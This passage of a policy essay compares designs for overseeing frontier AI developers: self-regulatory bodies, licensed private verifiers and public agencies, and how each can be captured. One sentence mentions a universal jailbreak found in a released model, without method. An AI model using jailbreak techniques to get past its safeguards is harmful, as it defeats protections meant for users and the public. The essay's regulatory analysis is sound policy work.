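A self-regulatory organisation that wrote one adequate set of rules might have little reason to improve it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, to propose a standard on a given subject, but according to Thomas, the Commission cannot impose consequences if NERC responds poorly. The Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers, so that it could set a deadline for a new rule and impose its own if the organisation failed to produce a good one.

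Inspectors would check how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. The inspectors would be separate from the staff who design the tests. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. This design would give testers far more information than the British and American institutes can get by agreement.

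Thomas argues that members would support enforcement because each wants its rivals to face scrutiny. This argument is less convincing when there are only a few members. A company that demands a harsh inspection of a competitor can expect one in return, so all of them may prefer mild inspections. He therefore also proposes a legal duty to enforce the rules, with a supervisor that can punish the organisation for neglecting that duty.

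The blueprint does not address publishing test results. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three tiers of disclosure, with public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They would fix the tiers before the first evaluation, because more tends to be kept secret when nobody has defined the limits. Public ratings would let outsiders compare how the organisation treated different developers, though they might not be able to tell from a rating alone that a finding had been softened.

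### Objections to self-regulation

FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply fully. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label risky brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, but SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

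SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding misconduct. One year is also a short time to judge a new power. The criticisms don't show that FINRA's members caused its leniency. A fair test would compare FINRA with a government agency that inspected similar firms. Public agencies, such as state bank supervisors, have also been lenient.

The PCAOB gets its money mainly from companies whose accounts the auditors check, rather than from the auditors, and the SEC appoints its board. Those protections did not stop an audit firm from influencing individual staff through jobs. In the PCAOB's worst scandal, KPMG hired several PCAOB staff, then obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC alleged that one of the people who leaked the lists was still at the PCAOB and was seeking a job at KPMG. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50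 million penalty for using the lists and for cheating on training exams.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts self-regulation as a possible part of AI regulation but not as a substitute for public oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns against a system that would entrench a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory.

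Thomas's blueprint partly answers these objections, since membership would be compulsory and a public agency would keep the final say. It would not satisfy someone who thinks companies should have no vote on rules that govern them. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal for a supervised organisation, argued in response that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that the new body would replace this with a formal, public process. But a company could vote on the board and still lobby the supervisor. In October, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen also accepted that self-regulation could be effective as long as government and other groups took part.

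A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute in August 2026 raised nearly the opposite worry, that government would gradually take over the private body. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, American stock exchanges largely governed themselves, with the SEC holding powers in reserve. After failures by the exchanges, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and the SEC came to review and alter many more of the exchanges' decisions. Courts have also pushed toward more SEC oversight. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC reviewed the expulsion.

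An AI organisation that could block a model's release would have similar power over a company's business, so courts would probably require close government supervision. This would add delays, although speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body. It would also bring back the president's influence. Thomas cannot fully avoid this problem, because a powerful private regulator needs government supervision to be lawful, and that supervision makes it less independent of politicians.

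### Licensed private verifiers

Under the third design, government sets the standards that models must meet and licenses private firms to check whether models meet them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, set out a general version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, and these regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Government would check whether each regulator achieved the required results and could withdraw its licence if it did not.

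The Cato Institute's version would create several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. A body for cyber risks might answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. The US center would set minimum requirements for all of them. Only a federal agency could impose a penalty or block a release, or at least an agency would have to review any such decision before it took effect. Gadinis says California has already begun registering AI auditors, but thinks they still lack a good written standard to audit against.

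Gadinis models an AI regulator on the board that writes international accounting standards. A 2001 reform separated the board from the industry that funded it. Members gave up their ties to firms, worked full-time and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has had a veto over who joins. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, which is good evidence that governments accept the board but weaker evidence that it is independent. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Commission, the board changed its rules without its normal consultation so that banks could avoid reporting some losses. Protecting the board from firms' money had not stopped politicians from pressing for a change that helped the firms.

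The main threat to independence from industry is that companies will choose a lenient verifier, much as Countrywide switched bank regulators. This can happen even if no verifier is openly biased. Suppose each verifier has an 80% chance of catching a certain danger, and their errors are independent. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model gets through.

| Verifiers that test the model | One pass is enough | Every verifier must pass it |
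|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

A company that can quietly approach five honest verifiers and use the best result has a 67% chance of getting a dangerous model approved. Requiring every test to be registered before it starts, and its result to be reported to government, would remove most of this advantage. It would not stop verifiers from becoming lenient to attract customers.

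Whether they do depends on what they stand to lose. A verifier has a financial reason to stay strict if:

qL > G

A private regulator licensed by government has a financial reason to avoid leniency if qL is greater than G, where G is the extra business it gains from leniency, L is the value of its licence and q is the chance that government discovers the leniency and revokes the licence. If G is $5 million and L is $50 million, q must be above 10%. If government retests one approved model in ten and catches 80% of the mistakes in the models it retests, q is 8%, which is too low. Retesting one in five raises q to 16%, which is enough, but government then needs its own capable testers and its own access to models.

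A regulatory market, in which government licenses private verifiers to oversee AI companies, works only if government can define an acceptable result, detect verifiers' failures and revoke their licences when necessary. All three are doubtful for advanced AI. There are still no agreed risk thresholds, and government might discover that a verifier had failed only after a catastrophe. If only two verifiers could test the leading models, government might also hesitate to close one.

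Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market of private regulators with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. Rewarding regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies learned to behave safely when regulators were vigilant, and vigilant regulators then caught nobody and earned no reward. Paying regulators by default, and withholding the money when they missed something they should have caught, worked better. That result depends on someone else discovering what the regulators missed.

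### Smaller safeguards

Any of the designs could include further protections, some of which have better evidence behind them than the designs themselves. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random to some of the factories and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Other staff remeasured the pollution at some factories, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

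Under the old system, auditors commonly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the experiment were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each mattered, but it is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own verifier. An AI licensing system could copy all these changes, although pollution is much easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

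Rotating evaluators between companies stops any one evaluator from growing too close to a company. The alternating bank examinations revealed which supervisors were lenient but did not make them stricter. Rotation would also do little to reduce evaluators' hopes of being hired by a company they test when almost every such company might hire them. Each new team would have to learn how the company's systems work, which could make it more reliant on the company's explanations.

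**A second tester.** As the table above shows, two independent tests can greatly reduce the chance of missing a danger if a warning from either one counts. They also produce more false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of safe models, the two together will wrongly flag 19%. This figure and those in the table hold only if the testers' errors are independent, so the second tester should come from a different organisation and use different methods. Retesting only a random sample would be cheaper and would still make a lenient evaluator worry about being caught.

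**Mandatory publication.** Public ratings let analysts at Moody's build a reputation, but public votes did not stop communications commissioners from favouring industry in their last year. Publication therefore works best when outsiders can check the judgement. According to Gadinis, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and published the result. Other researchers could in principle try to confirm such a finding, but they would learn little from a bare statement that a model had passed.

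**Academic secondments.** A university researcher on a two-year secondment to the regulator has a job to return to outside the companies, which weakens the temptation to please them as future employers. There seems to be no study of whether such secondees are more independent. Some will depend on companies for computing or grants, and others will want a company job later. Because stays are short, the regulator also loses some of what secondees learn.

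Secondments from companies are riskier. The SEC accountants who overlooked errors in their old firm's work improved with years at the agency, but a secondee would return to the company before that could happen. Thomas would use secondees on the committees that draft rules, and Nguyen and colleagues would use them to build shared testing equipment. Both uses are safer than letting them judge models, but an engineer who helps build a test knows its weaknesses and may take that knowledge back to the employer.

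### The channels each design leaves open

The table covers the best realistic version of each design: a public agency with a statute, a self-regulatory organisation with compulsory membership, and verifiers that need a government licence.

| Channel | Public agency | Self-regulatory organisation | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | **Open.** Special pay narrows the gap with industry, but staff may still hope to join a company | **Partly closed.** Market pay removes much of the reason to leave, but secondees return to companies | **Open.** Staff can join the companies they test |
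| Money | **Closed** if taxes or a permanent levy pay for it | **Mostly closed** by a levy on computing, though some developers also provide computing | **Open** if companies choose and pay their verifier; **mostly closed** if government assigns verifiers and pays them from a pool |
| Information | **Mostly closed** by legal access, but officials must know what to ask for | **Mostly closed** by compulsory inspections, but company votes may weaken the rules | **Open** unless the licence guarantees full access and companies cannot drop a verifier that asks too much |
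| Political pressure on a company's behalf | **Open.** The president can replace the head | **Partly closed.** The president cannot dismiss the board, but controls the agency that approves its rules and budget | **Partly closed.** Politicians do not run the verifiers, but can influence standards and licences |
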